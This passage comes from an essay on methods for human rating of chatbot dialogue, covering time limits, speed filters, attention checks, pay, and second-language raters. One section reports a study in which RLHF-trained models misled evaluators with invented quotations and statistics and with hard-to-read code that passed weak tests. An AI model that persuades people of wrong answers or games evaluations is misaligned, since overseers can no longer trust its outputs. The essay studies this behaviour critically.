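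Raters also speed up with practice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled tweets by sentiment. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The time per tweet was almost the same whether all three agreed, two agreed or none agreed, and the researchers concluded that speed and quality changed independently.

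They measured quality by agreement, though, and raters who have settled into a routine can agree without paying much attention. All three raters gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on, and confusion between "negative" and "neutral" increased in the later batches. Their speed could reflect skill, boredom or both.

Very long rating times can be as suspicious as very short ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), where people scored answers from language models, two annotators' scores were within one point of each other in 84% of cases and more than two points apart in 8%. The researchers traced many of the big disagreements to people who gave several answers the same score after a very brief look, or who took more than 1,000 seconds. A rater who takes that long may have been interrupted and forgotten part of the text.

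The score itself can also affect how long a rating takes. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), high ratings took less time than low ones. In late 2023, the study collected ratings of LLM answers to questions about climate change. Three raters with relevant education scored each answer for style, clarity, correct language, tone, accuracy, specificity, completeness and the handling of uncertainty, on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement with a favourable statement) to 5 (complete agreement).

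Part of this difference came from the form, which asked for reasons for ratings of 1 or 2. But ratings also got quicker from 3 to 5, where the form asked for nothing extra, and 1s and 2s took different amounts of time even though both required reasons. Perhaps raters need time to decide how serious a fault is, but can click "agree" right away if they spot none. Inattentive raters who approve everything would produce the same pattern, so it's impossible to tell from the times alone which explanation is right.

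Bulian and colleagues also found that raters judged accuracy faster than the other three content qualities, which is surprising because checking facts should take longer. The instructions let raters check outside sources quickly but discouraged extensive research, and many raters probably relied on what they already knew.

### When experimenters set a maximum

Time limits can improve some judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had CrowdFlower workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, under several kinds of time limit or with no limit. They measured quality by agreement with editorial judgements. Time limits improved overall quality, and 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results.

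At 25 to 30 seconds each, 30 documents take 750 to 900 seconds. This fits well with the results of Qarout and colleagues, where accuracy was always poor below 500 seconds. A deadline may help by keeping people's attention on the document. It may also deter workers who like to do several jobs at once, in which case the improvement comes from having different workers.

A person reading 240 words a minute reads 120 words in 30 seconds. That is often enough to judge a document's relevance, because a title and a few sentences usually reveal its topic. But 120 words is only 8% of a 1,500-word dialogue, and coherence depends on how the turns fit together. In the meeting-room exchange, the only incoherent turn was the last one.

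Raters who read only part of a dialogue are most likely to miss contradictions, because they have to see both of the conflicting turns. If the two turns fall at random points in the dialogue, a rater who reads only the first half sees both 25% of the time, and one who reads only the first fifth sees both 4% of the time. Repetitive wording or bad grammar is much easier to notice, since a single passage may contain the whole fault. A time limit that works for scoring fluency could therefore be far too short for scoring consistency in the same conversations.

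Long reading tasks suggest how large this effect can be. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words, written by people who had read the whole text. Other workers had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a phrase, and chose the right one of four options 48.2% of the time. When groups of three people worked without a time limit, the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

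Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. If people make mistakes independently, a majority of three reaches 93.5% when each person is right about 85% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each person must be right more often to reach that figure. Either way, the gap between them and the timed workers is very large. It is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because Pang and colleagues paid the writers a bonus for questions that most timed workers got wrong.

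Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of question. The researchers mixed in easy questions that a worker could answer by searching for a quotation or ruling out silly options, and the timed workers got 83.8% of those right. They were clearly making an effort, but 45 seconds was not enough time for questions that required understanding the whole text.

Other researchers have used the same collection with longer limits, though none of these limits leaves time to read a typical text.

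| Time limit | Words read at 240 a minute | Share of a 4,000-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 180 | 4.5% |
| 60 seconds | 240 | 6% |
| 90 seconds | 360 | 9% |
| 120 seconds | 480 | 12% |
| 3 minutes | 720 | 18% |

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. Workers chose between two answers, sometimes with the help of short extracts or written arguments for each answer. The limit was 60 seconds at first, but several people complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time. The researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half of the next round's questions, and accuracy rose only very slightly. In the last round, half of the questions had a 90-second limit and half had 120, and accuracy was generally a little lower at 120. Parrish and colleagues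 concluded that varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference.

Parrish and colleagues never tested 60 and 120 seconds in the same round, and many of the workers had more practice by the time the limit was 120 seconds. That should have favoured the longer limit, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing. However, an extra minute only lets someone skim 12% of a long story instead of 6%. The pilot is good evidence that a little more time for skimming doesn't help much, but it doesn't show what happens when people have enough time to read everything. The researchers accept that 120 seconds may still have been too short.

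Many of the workers also finished with time to spare, so a longer limit would not have helped them. In the main study, which had a 90-second limit, median completion times ranged from 54 to 69 seconds depending on what the worker had to read. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate.

More time seems to help people evaluate what they read when there is room for improvement. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the time available and access to an LLM. People with sufficient time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The effect on the combined score was clear (F(1,381) = 23.29, p < 0.001) but modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation that the experiment's other factors left unexplained.

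A generous limit improved relevance judgements in this study, while short limits had improved them for Maddalena and colleagues. The tasks were different, and a deadline that suits a quick check can be too tight when relevance is only one part of a larger evaluation. The extra time was also less useful to people who relied on an LLM. With sufficient time, those who could use the LLM throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it, though the researchers advise caution about such small differences. More time may not lead to more careful reading if raters have a chatbot open.

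### Three minutes to catch a wrong answer

AI safety researchers often cite an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) as evidence that hurried people miss mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a separate reward model that imitates human ratings. The experiment tested whether this training makes a model's outputs more correct or only more convincing.

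The researchers used two models with about seven billion parameters each, very small by current standards. A version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions from the *QuALITY* collection by choosing one of two options and writing an argument for it. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers trained the Llama 2 model separately with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. DeepSeek-Coder received a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

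People then evaluated outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the question answering, 35 native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programming, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

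| Task and training reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved of them more often. After the models were trained, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers to two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing quotations and statistics, some of them invented. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

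Every evaluator had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, so the study can't isolate the effect of the time limit. Haste doesn't explain why the trained models fooled people more often, because evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540).

A longer limit might still have changed the results. In three minutes, the evaluators could read less than a fifth of a typical text, and they used all the time they had, which suggests that many would have kept reading. An experiment could give half of the evaluators three minutes and the other half thirty. If false positives rose by 24 points in both groups, the trained model's arguments would be persuasive even to people who had time to check them. A much smaller rise in the thirty-minute group would mean that the effect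 of the training depended mostly on the short time limit.

Later work on this study has focused on how the researchers trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to reward bad behaviour. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. On ICLR Blogposts, they describe their evidence as partial but argue that the bugs alone are enough to cast doubt on the conclusions.

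If Chandna and colleagues are right, the study is poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. Its findings about raters are less affected, because the evaluators accepted far more of one set of wrong answers than of the other, regardless of how the model came to write them. Careful, experienced and well-paid evaluators still failed to find most of the errors in that set within three minutes.

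### When experimenters set a minimum

A short compulsory delay can change how people judge the same question. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Those who waited relied more on the rule's wording and less on its purpose. For example, a guide dog in a shop breaks the wording of a "no dogs" rule but probably not its purpose.

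This matters for validity because the two groups were applying different criteria. Something similar could happen with a word like "helpful", where a hurried rater might go by an agent's friendly tone and one who has to wait might check whether the agent booked the right room. However, the experiment can't show whether the deadline or the delay changed people's judgements, because it had no group that chose its own pace.

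Delays are harder to enforce when they last several minutes and nobody is watching. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and 41.5% said that when a task has a minimum time, they spend the extra time working on other things. The paper also quotes an online forum post by a worker who, after a warning about working too fast, finished a survey, made lunch and then submitted it.

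These 41.5% of workers aren't necessarily careless, since someone who has read a dialogue properly in four minutes has no reason to stare at it for two more. But a minimum time makes the recorded times an unreliable measure of how long people worked. Without a minimum, a time of 40 seconds on a 1,500-word dialogue is a useful warning. With a six-minute minimum, a rater who skimmed for 40 seconds and a rater who read every word can both submit at six minutes, so the experimenter can no longer use their times to tell them apart.

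The survey closed after 207 people had taken it, so it was more likely to include people who spend a lot of time on the site or work quickly. The researchers discarded 59 responses as spam or incomplete. Workers were also describing their own behaviour, so some may not have admitted to filling time.

Very short minimum times do less harm. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a project on how long everyday events last, required crowdworkers to spend at least five seconds on each task. That stops automated clicking and barely delays honest workers, but it does not show that anyone thought about the answer.

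### Speed filters

Many researchers let raters work at their own pace and delete the fastest ratings afterwards. The climate study shows that this can bias the results, because a speed filter removes more high scores than low ones if people approve of good answers faster than they criticise bad ones.

If a chatbot's 100 scores are 40 fives, 40 fours and 20 threes, its average is 4.2. A filter that removes half of the fives, a quarter of the fours and none of the threes would lower the average to 4.0, although the conversations haven't changed. The filter may distort a comparison between chatbots less. A second chatbot with 20 fives, 40 fours and 40 threes would fall from 3.8 to about 3.6, so the gap would stay at about 0.4. But a researcher who wants to measure how good one chatbot is would get a score that is too low.

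A single cut-off is also unfair to raters who judge short conversations. Bulian and colleagues found that answers from one older model took less time to screen because they were often shorter. Any cut-off should depend on the number of words and allow for fluent readers. A minimum of 60 seconds for a 1,500-word dialogue would remove only people who apparently read 1,500 words a minute or more, while a minimum of six minutes would remove anyone who reads slightly faster than average. Raters working in a second language often need more time, so a filter for slow work could disproportionately remove them.

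Some researchers delete a fixed percentage of the fastest and slowest responses, which removes people even when everyone has worked carefully. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4% of workers said their work had been unfairly rejected for being too fast. Rejected workers lose the payment, and their approval rate falls, which can limit the tasks they can take in future. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work because of its timing unless the speed is humanly impossible.

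Speed is more informative when combined with other signs. Quick ratings are little cause for concern if the rater's scores vary sensibly with the conversations, but much more suspicious if the rater gives everything the same score. This second combination was behind many of the large disagreements in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. Experimenters can fix the speed cut-off before they see any scores, so that they don't choose one that happens to favour their own system, and then report the results with and without the deleted ratings.

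*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* filtered by agreement instead of speed, removing unreliable responses from each batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. The remaining labels may well be better, but that alpha doesn't measure how reliably people can do the task, because 0.6 was the stopping point for the filtering.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item that any attentive person should answer correctly. Parrish and colleagues made about 10% of their tasks into checks, for example by pairing a wrong answer with an argument about a different question. Workers who had done at least five checks and fell below 60% accuracy could not continue. This rule excluded only 6.2% of workers, and the median accuracy on the checks was 88.9%.

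Someone who guesses on five checks with two options each has an even chance of getting at least three right, which is enough to pass. A worker with the median accuracy would fail only about 1% of the time. Guessers become easier to catch as the checks add up, which is why Parrish and colleagues kept monitoring accuracy throughout. A dialogue experiment in which each person rates six conversations can't include enough checks to catch guessers reliably. The bad bot that Ji and colleagues used was a more efficient check, because each worker gave it several ratings.

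Passing a check also doesn't mean that someone can do the real task. The timed workers in *QuALITY* got 83.8% of the easy check questions right but only 48.2% of the ordinary ones. They were trying, but they didn't have enough time. An experimenter who saw only the check score might wrongly conclude that 45 seconds was enough.

Even qualified raters may miss harder checks that resemble the real task, such as a subtle contradiction hidden in a dialogue. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 question-and-answer pairs, each with one specific flaw, and gave them to raters who had already passed an admission test. At least one of three raters identified the flaw in 83% of the answers, a majority did in 60%, and all three did in 33%. Adding these shares gives the average number of raters who found each flaw, 1.77 out of 3, so on average, a rater found 59% of the flaws.

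If an experimenter used three such planted flaws as checks and required raters to find two, about 37% of these qualified raters would fail. To decide whose scores to discard, an experimenter needs checks that careful people almost never fail. Planted flaws work better for comparing groups of raters, for example under different time limits.

### Pay per item and pay per hour

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so working faster earns them more per hour. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) paid people $1.75 to compare two LLM responses, based on seven minutes of work at $15 an hour. Someone who finishes in half that time earns $30 an hour. By the same method, rating the 1,500-word dialogue on eight scores would pay about $1.90. This method protects careful workers from very low pay, but workers can still earn more per hour by skimming.

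Malaviya and colleagues also paid one rate for different amounts of work. Some raters only said which response they preferred and why. Others first checked each response against a list of the user's requirements, about nine on average. If items vary that much in length, a flat rate encourages raters to rush the longest ones, so payment should depend on dialogue length and the number of questions.

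A bonus for correct answers can make careful work pay more per task than guessing but less per hour. To discourage guessing, Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per task plus $0.40 for a correct answer. A worker who takes 90 seconds per task and is right 65% of the time earns an average of $0.41 per task, or $16.40 an hour. A worker who guesses between the two answers averages $0.35 per task, but at 15 seconds per guess, that comes to $84 an hour for as long as the tasks last. Parrish and colleagues therefore needed the attention checks to keep guessers out.

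In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73.0% of workers said that bonuses increase their effort, and 49.3% said the same of higher pay. But Beck and colleagues tested bonuses for accuracy in an experiment and found no consistent effect. Workers may overestimate how they respond to money, or they may distrust bonuses that a researcher can decide not to pay. Very high pay also makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour and not much more.

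Accuracy bonuses are also hard to use for dialogue quality because there is usually no correct score to compare ratings with. An experimenter could pay raters for agreeing with the majority, but then a rater who alone notices a contradiction would lose money by reporting it.

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it gives raters a reason to work slowly and requires a trustworthy record of their hours. Huang and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers overestimated their working time by 38%. None of the experiments described here compared hourly pay with pay per item, so the case for hourly pay rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measured improvement in the ratings. It is most practical with a small group of raters whom the experimenter knows and can train, and who expect to be hired again.

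## Evidence on raters working in a second language

Raters who learned English as a second language may read English conversations more slowly than native speakers. They may also understand the conversation differently, or interpret the words on the rating scale as stronger or weaker than native speakers do. Experimenters need to distinguish these last two effects because correcting one may not correct the other.

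A rater who grew up speaking Spanish and scores the meeting-room exchange for warmth in English might misread the dialogue or the scale. They might not notice that the scheduling agent's thanks are oddly effusive, given that the room is too small. They might also find "very warm" milder than its Spanish equivalent, and so choose it more readily. A Spanish version of the scale might solve the second problem without making the dialogue easier to judge.

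### Emotional labels feel weaker in a second language

The main evidence about scales comes from marketing research. *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research* (de Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues, 2011) compared ratings on first-language and second-language scales in nine studies with over 1,000 respondents. The "anchor" is an endpoint label, and the effect is unrelated to anchoring bias. The paper builds on earlier findings that emotional words feel less intense in a second language, probably because people have fewer and less emotional memories connected with those words. If "very happy" feels weaker, a moderately happy person is closer to it and picks a higher number.

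In one study, 61 Dutch students on degree programmes taught partly or entirely in English watched a short animated film without words and rated how strongly it portrayed ten emotions, from 0 to 6. The average rating was 3.95 on the English scale and 3.43 on the Dutch one. Both positive and negative emotions got higher ratings on the English scale, so it didn't just make the film seem more positive. The researchers also asked 88 other people how much stronger each emotion word felt in Dutch than in English. Words with a larger difference in strength tended to show a larger difference in ratings (a rank correlation of 0.73, though across only ten words).

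Higher ratings in a second language are probably not due only to English emotion words being weaker than Dutch ones, even for native English speakers. In a taste test in Brussels, 120 people who spoke both French and Dutch rated their feelings about a chocolate on 7-point scales. Each language was the first language of about half of them. Ratings averaged 3.36 in participants' second language and 3.02 in their first, and the size of the difference did not depend on whether French or Dutch was the first language.

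The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In another study, 112 people rated how intense "feeling happy" seemed in each language, and then how happy an advertisement made them. The advertisement scored 0.83 points higher on the English scale. When de Langhe and colleagues adjusted for the label's perceived intensity, the difference fell only to 0.66. One rating of one phrase is a crude measure, so weak labels may explain more of the difference than this result suggests, but something else could also be contributing.

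The effect was about the same when every point on the scale had a label instead of only the endpoints. It also persisted when the emotion word appeared only in the question. In that study, students rated how happy and how sad a research session had made them, from "not at all" to "very", and both averages were 0.84 points higher in English. Questionnaires about dialogue often have this form, with the quality being rated named in the question and neutral words on the scale.

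### The text and the scale can have opposite effects

Researchers usually give second-language raters the dialogue and the scale in the same language. De Langhe and colleagues varied the language of the text and the language of the scale separately in a study of six advertisements. Each of the 155 Dutch participants read three advertisements in Dutch and three in English, and rated all six on 9-point scales in either Dutch or English.

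| Scale | Advertisement | "Emotional" | "Informative" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | First language | 4.55 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| First language | Second language | 4.10 | 4.99 | 5.22 |
| Second language | First language | 4.91 | 5.30 | 4.96 |
| Second language | Second language | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.35 |

Participants rated advertisements as less emotional when the ads were in their second language (4.38 against 4.73), but they gave higher emotional ratings when the rating scales were in their second language (4.79 against 4.33). The two effects were independent. They nearly cancelled out for people who read everything in English, whose average rating was 4.66, compared with 4.55 for people who read everything in Dutch.

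This complicates the obvious remedy of translating the scale. De Langhe and colleagues call first-language questions the most appropriate solution, which makes sense for a wordless film or a chocolate. But people who read an English advertisement and rated it on a Dutch scale gave an average of 4.10, the furthest of the three averages from the all-Dutch figure. Translating only the scale in a dialogue experiment could similarly make second-language raters' warmth scores less comparable with everyone else's. However, English text may actually feel less emotional to these raters, in which case the lower score accurately reflects their experience.

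The language of the scale did not significantly affect ratings of how informative or how good the advertisements were. Ratings of "good" were about 0.2 points higher when the scale and the advertisement were in the same language, which is another small reason not to translate only one of them. A study of an armchair showed a similar contrast between emotional and practical questions. Ratings were further from the midpoint in English on a scale from "I hate it" to "I love it" (2.03 points against 1.39), but not on a scale from "poorly made" to "well made" (1.68 against 1.75).

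By analogy, scale language is most likely to affect dialogue scores that measure feelings, such as warmth, enjoyment or how much the rater loved talking to the agent. Coherence, consistency and informativeness resemble the judgements that scale language did not affect. Naturalness and engagement are harder to classify. The wording of the question may matter as much as the quality being rated, because de Langhe and colleagues suspect that even "good" could show the effect if raters were asked how they feel about something instead of what they think of it.

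Applying these findings to dialogue is an inference, because they come from studies of advertisements, films and furniture. Eight of the nine studies used Dutch speakers, mostly students, with English as their second language. De Langhe and colleagues also did not test Likert scales on which raters agree or disagree with statements, a format many dialogue researchers use.

### Faces, colours and a null result

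Two of the nine studies tested remedies that don't require translation. In the first, students rated the happiness and sadness in the animated film on a scale from 0 to 4. With words alone, they averaged 2.52 in English and 2.04 in Dutch. When the researchers added a row of increasingly happy or sad emoticons, the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of 2.21 and 2.22. In the other study, students used a scale from 0 to 6 to rate how emotional some skin-care advertisements were, and adding red circles of increasing intensity had a similar effect. The averages were 3.73 and 3.23 without the circles, and 3.46 in both languages with them.

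In both studies, the English ratings fell and the Dutch ones rose, so the emoticons may also have changed how first-language raters used the scale. An experimenter who adds emoticons therefore shouldn't compare the new averages with those from an earlier words-only questionnaire.

Frances, Pueyo and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Foreign Smiles*, found no effect of language on the ratings. They had 84 Spanish speakers, and then another 130, rate photographs of faces blended in six steps from happy to sad. Half of each group worked in Spanish and half in English. The scale had either six verbal labels or six shades of grey.

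On a scale from sad to happy, weaker labels should lower the scores of sad faces and raise those of happy faces. The overall average could stay the same, so it is a poor test of the effect. But Frances and colleagues also checked whether ratings changed more steeply from sad to happy faces in one language than in the other, and found no difference in either experiment. That test combined the verbal and grey scales, which would have diluted an effect limited to the verbal scale.

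The task may explain the different result. Each face had six versions and there were six labels, so participants could match them almost as if each face had a correct answer. The strength of a label matters less there than when someone rates how much they enjoyed a conversation. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that second-language scales always make emotional ratings more extreme.

The grey scale made people rate all the faces as happier than they did with words, by about 0.3 points in one experiment and 0.4 in the other. Adding colours to the words, as De Langhe and colleagues did, looks safer than replacing the words.

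### How well language learners label text

Changing the scale doesn't help a rater who misreads the conversation. In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) measured how well 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian could label text in the language they were learning. The learners had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, decide whether one sentence followed from another, mark names, and find the answer to a question in a passage. Some could use a dictionary, while others saw a machine translation beside the text. Three native speakers of each language did the same tasks.

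| Group | Correct out of 10 | Agreement between pairs | Minutes per 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.07 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.92 |
| Learners with a translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.49 |

The agreement figures are F1 scores between two people's labels. On average, learners got about one more item in ten wrong than native speakers and took 64% longer. Among learners with dictionaries, accuracy rose only modestly with proficiency, from an average of 7.40 items right for beginners to 7.86 for intermediate learners and 7.99 for advanced learners.

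Combining several learners' answers removed many of their mistakes. On the positive-or-negative task, which is the closest to scoring a conversation, a single learner got about 25 of 120 items wrong, while the majority answer got about 16 wrong. A single native speaker got 12 wrong, and the majority answer 10. Across all the tasks, the learners' combined labels had 21.5 errors per 120 items and the native speakers' had 19, and Yoo and colleagues conclude that the learners' combined labels are nearly as accurate. However, the learners' vote combined six people and the native speakers' vote only three. With three learners, the vote made between 22 and 23 errors, which is still fairly close.

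A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share. One Indonesian question used a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" but should be understood as "religion". All the learners got the question wrong, and all the native speakers answered it correctly. Idioms, sarcasm and politeness could cause the same problem in a dialogue experiment. If they did, hiring more second-language raters would make the experimenter more confident in the wrong score without correcting it.

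Learners of English did better with translations than with dictionaries (7.84 against 7.21), while learners of Korean and Indonesian did better with dictionaries. Yoo and colleagues think the quality of machine translation explains the difference. Machine translation has improved since 2022, so the advantage of dictionaries may have shrunk.

A more basic objection to translating dialogue is that it replaces the wording the rater is supposed to judge. A translation could help a rater decide whether the agent booked the right room, but it can also make a stiff reply fluent or a natural one stiff, so a naturalness score would partly measure the translation system. A dictionary avoids this problem because it leaves the original wording in place.

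The labelling tasks also had correct answers, and most of the texts were short. Keeping track of who said what over 30 turns is harder, and nobody has correct coherence scores to check the raters against.

### What a fixed time limit does to slower readers

At 240 words a minute, a rater needs about seven and a half minutes to read and score the 1,500-word dialogue from the previous section, so an experimenter might allow eight. A second-language rater who takes 64% longer to read needs ten and a quarter minutes for the reading alone. If this rater sets aside 80 seconds for the eight scores, they can read only 65% of the dialogue in eight minutes.

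If two turns at random points in the dialogue contradict each other, this rater sees both only 42% of the time. They will probably give higher consistency scores than the first-language raters, and the experimenter may conclude that second-language raters are lenient or don't understand English well, when this rater might have caught the contradiction with four more minutes.

The 64% figure is a rough guide. It includes the time learners spent looking up words or reading translations, and the difference varied widely between tasks. Learners took two and a half to four times as long as native speakers to judge whether texts were positive or negative, but only slightly longer to mark names, and not at every level. A fluent rater who uses English every day may be barely slower. An experimenter can check by running a pilot without a time limit and recording the times for each language group.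 If a limit is necessary, it should suit the slower readers, since faster ones can submit early.

### Nobody seems to have tested this on LLM dialogue

No published experiment appears to have had first-language and second-language raters score the same conversations with or between LLMs. Finch and colleagues grouped their raters by expertise and by whether they had taken part in the conversation, not by first language. The closest evidence is about stories, slang and online comments.

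In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two raters each from China, Indonesia and Egypt scored short stories that language models had written in English and in the local language. All the raters were native speakers of their local language and proficient in English, and they scored the stories from 1 to 10. The table shows the correlation between the two raters' scores.

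| Country | Fluency: English / local language | Coherence: English / local language |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| Egypt | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 |

The ratings don't establish that people judge fluency unreliably in a second language, because the English and local-language stories were different texts and the English ones were much more alike in quality. For Egypt, average fluency scores across models and prompts ranged from 8.5 to 9.1 in English and from 1.6 to 5.4 in Arabic. Tonga and colleagues suggest that raters had different tastes in English style, and that some cultural expressions sound less natural in English than in the original.

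A narrower range of quality among the English stories could alone produce a large difference in correlation. Suppose two raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points in both languages. If the true quality of the Arabic stories has a standard deviation of 1.5, the raters' scores will correlate at 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.7²), or 0.82. If the standard deviation for the English stories is only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.16. The Chinese raters' English fluency scores also covered a narrow range but still correlated at 0.6, so the narrow range may not explain everything. However, two raters per country are too few to separate the effect of language from the habits of individual raters.

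Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, tested something closer to conversation. They recruited 234 speakers of Spanish, German or Chinese who described themselves as fluent in English, and taught them eight recent slang expressions, such as "reheat nachos" (to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album). Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how appropriately two sample messages used each expression. Some had seen the expression only in a social media post, while others also had a dictionary page or one of three kinds of AI help.

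Their ratings differed from the average of two native speakers' ratings by 2.22 points, and none of the help significantly reduced this difference. In a dialogue experiment, such raters might not notice an agent misusing slang, even with a definition on the screen.

The paper gives no equivalent figure for native speakers, so it is unclear how much of the 2.22 points comes from language. Native speakers would not have matched the standard perfectly either. The standard rested on only two people's ratings per message, and the researchers had used those ratings to pick one poor and one good message for each expression, which tends to make the standard too extreme. Native speakers also disagree about slang. Native evaluators gave messages written by other native speakers an average of only 7.67 out of 10 for appropriateness.

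The participants also wrote their own messages, and 144 native speakers rated them. An AI explanation of the expression's meaning and use improved these ratings compared with no help. However, this part measures second-language writing, so it can't show how well the participants would rate messages.

*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020) trained classifiers on different groups' labels of personal attacks in online comments, and found that the classifiers' performance differed significantly with the labellers' first language, age and education. The groups probably disagreed about when a rude comment counted as an attack. People with different first languages also tend to come from different countries and may have different ideas about what is acceptable, so the result doesn't mean that second-language labellers misread the comments.

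A direct test would have both groups score the same LLM conversations, some with planted faults. Contradictions would test whether raters follow the content, and phrases that sound translated would test whether they notice unnatural language. Varying the language of the dialogue and the scale separately, as de Langhe and colleagues did, would show which one caused any difference. Recruitment could follow Frances and colleagues, who matched their groups on age, daily use of English, the age at which they learned it and scores on a short vocabulary test.

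### Noise, constant shifts and missed faults

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can at least work out what each kind of error would do to their results. If second-language raters are sometimes confused in unpredictable ways, their scores contain more random error. This makes a difference between two agents look smaller in standard deviations, because the random error increases the spread of the scores:

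observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The table applies this to a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations. It assumes that each conversation has one independent score and that the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05.

| Reliability | Observed effect | Conversations needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | about 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | about 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | about 128 |

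A fall in reliability from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore raises the cost by 60%. No study has shown that second-language raters would lower reliability this much, and we can't infer it from the figures from Yoo and colleagues, because agreement on labels isn't the same as reliability. But noisy raters may still be worth hiring if they are easier to find.

The experimenter could instead collect several scores for each conversation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the scores of four raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.8. This design needs 80 conversations with four scores each, or 320 scores per agent, compared with 128 for the design with one score per conversation. When agents can easily produce more conversations, it makes more sense to score more conversations once each, as long as enough different raters share the work.

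A constant shift is less of a problem. Like a difference in strictness, it cancels out of a comparison between two agents if the same raters score both, or if second-language raters provide the same share of each agent's scores. Unequal shares distort the comparison. Suppose second-language raters add 0.4 points to every warmth score, and two agents deserve 3.2 and 3.7. If these raters provide 20% of the first agent's scores and 60% of the second's, the averages become 3.28 and 3.94, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.66. Even when the same raters score both agents, the shift can still make a claim about one agent's score wrong, such as a claim that it scores above 4 for warmth.

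The shift may also vary between people. De Langhe and colleagues suggest adding first language to the statistical model if it is too late to change the questionnaire, but they warn that this assumes the same shift for everyone in a language group. Someone who has worked in English for 20 years may respond to "very happy" much as a native speaker does. The shift also can't be constant near the top of the scale, because a rater who would already have given a 5 can't go higher.

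Missed faults are the most serious problem, because they affect some agents more than others. Suppose one agent writes idiomatic English and another uses phrases that sound translated. First-language raters might give them 4.2 and 3.4 for naturalness, while raters who don't notice the odd phrases give both 4.2. The gap disappears even though the same people rated both agents, and a larger sample doesn't restore it.

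Research on machine translation has found this pattern among people without translation expertise. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), non-experts were more lenient than professional translators and saw a smaller gap between human and machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier work on 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher for fluency and adequacy than professionals did. The groups differed in training but not necessarily in first language, so these studies show only that using less sensitive raters can hide a real difference. Second-language raters may be less sensitive to idiom than native speakers but still notice a wrong booking just as well.

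### When to require native speakers

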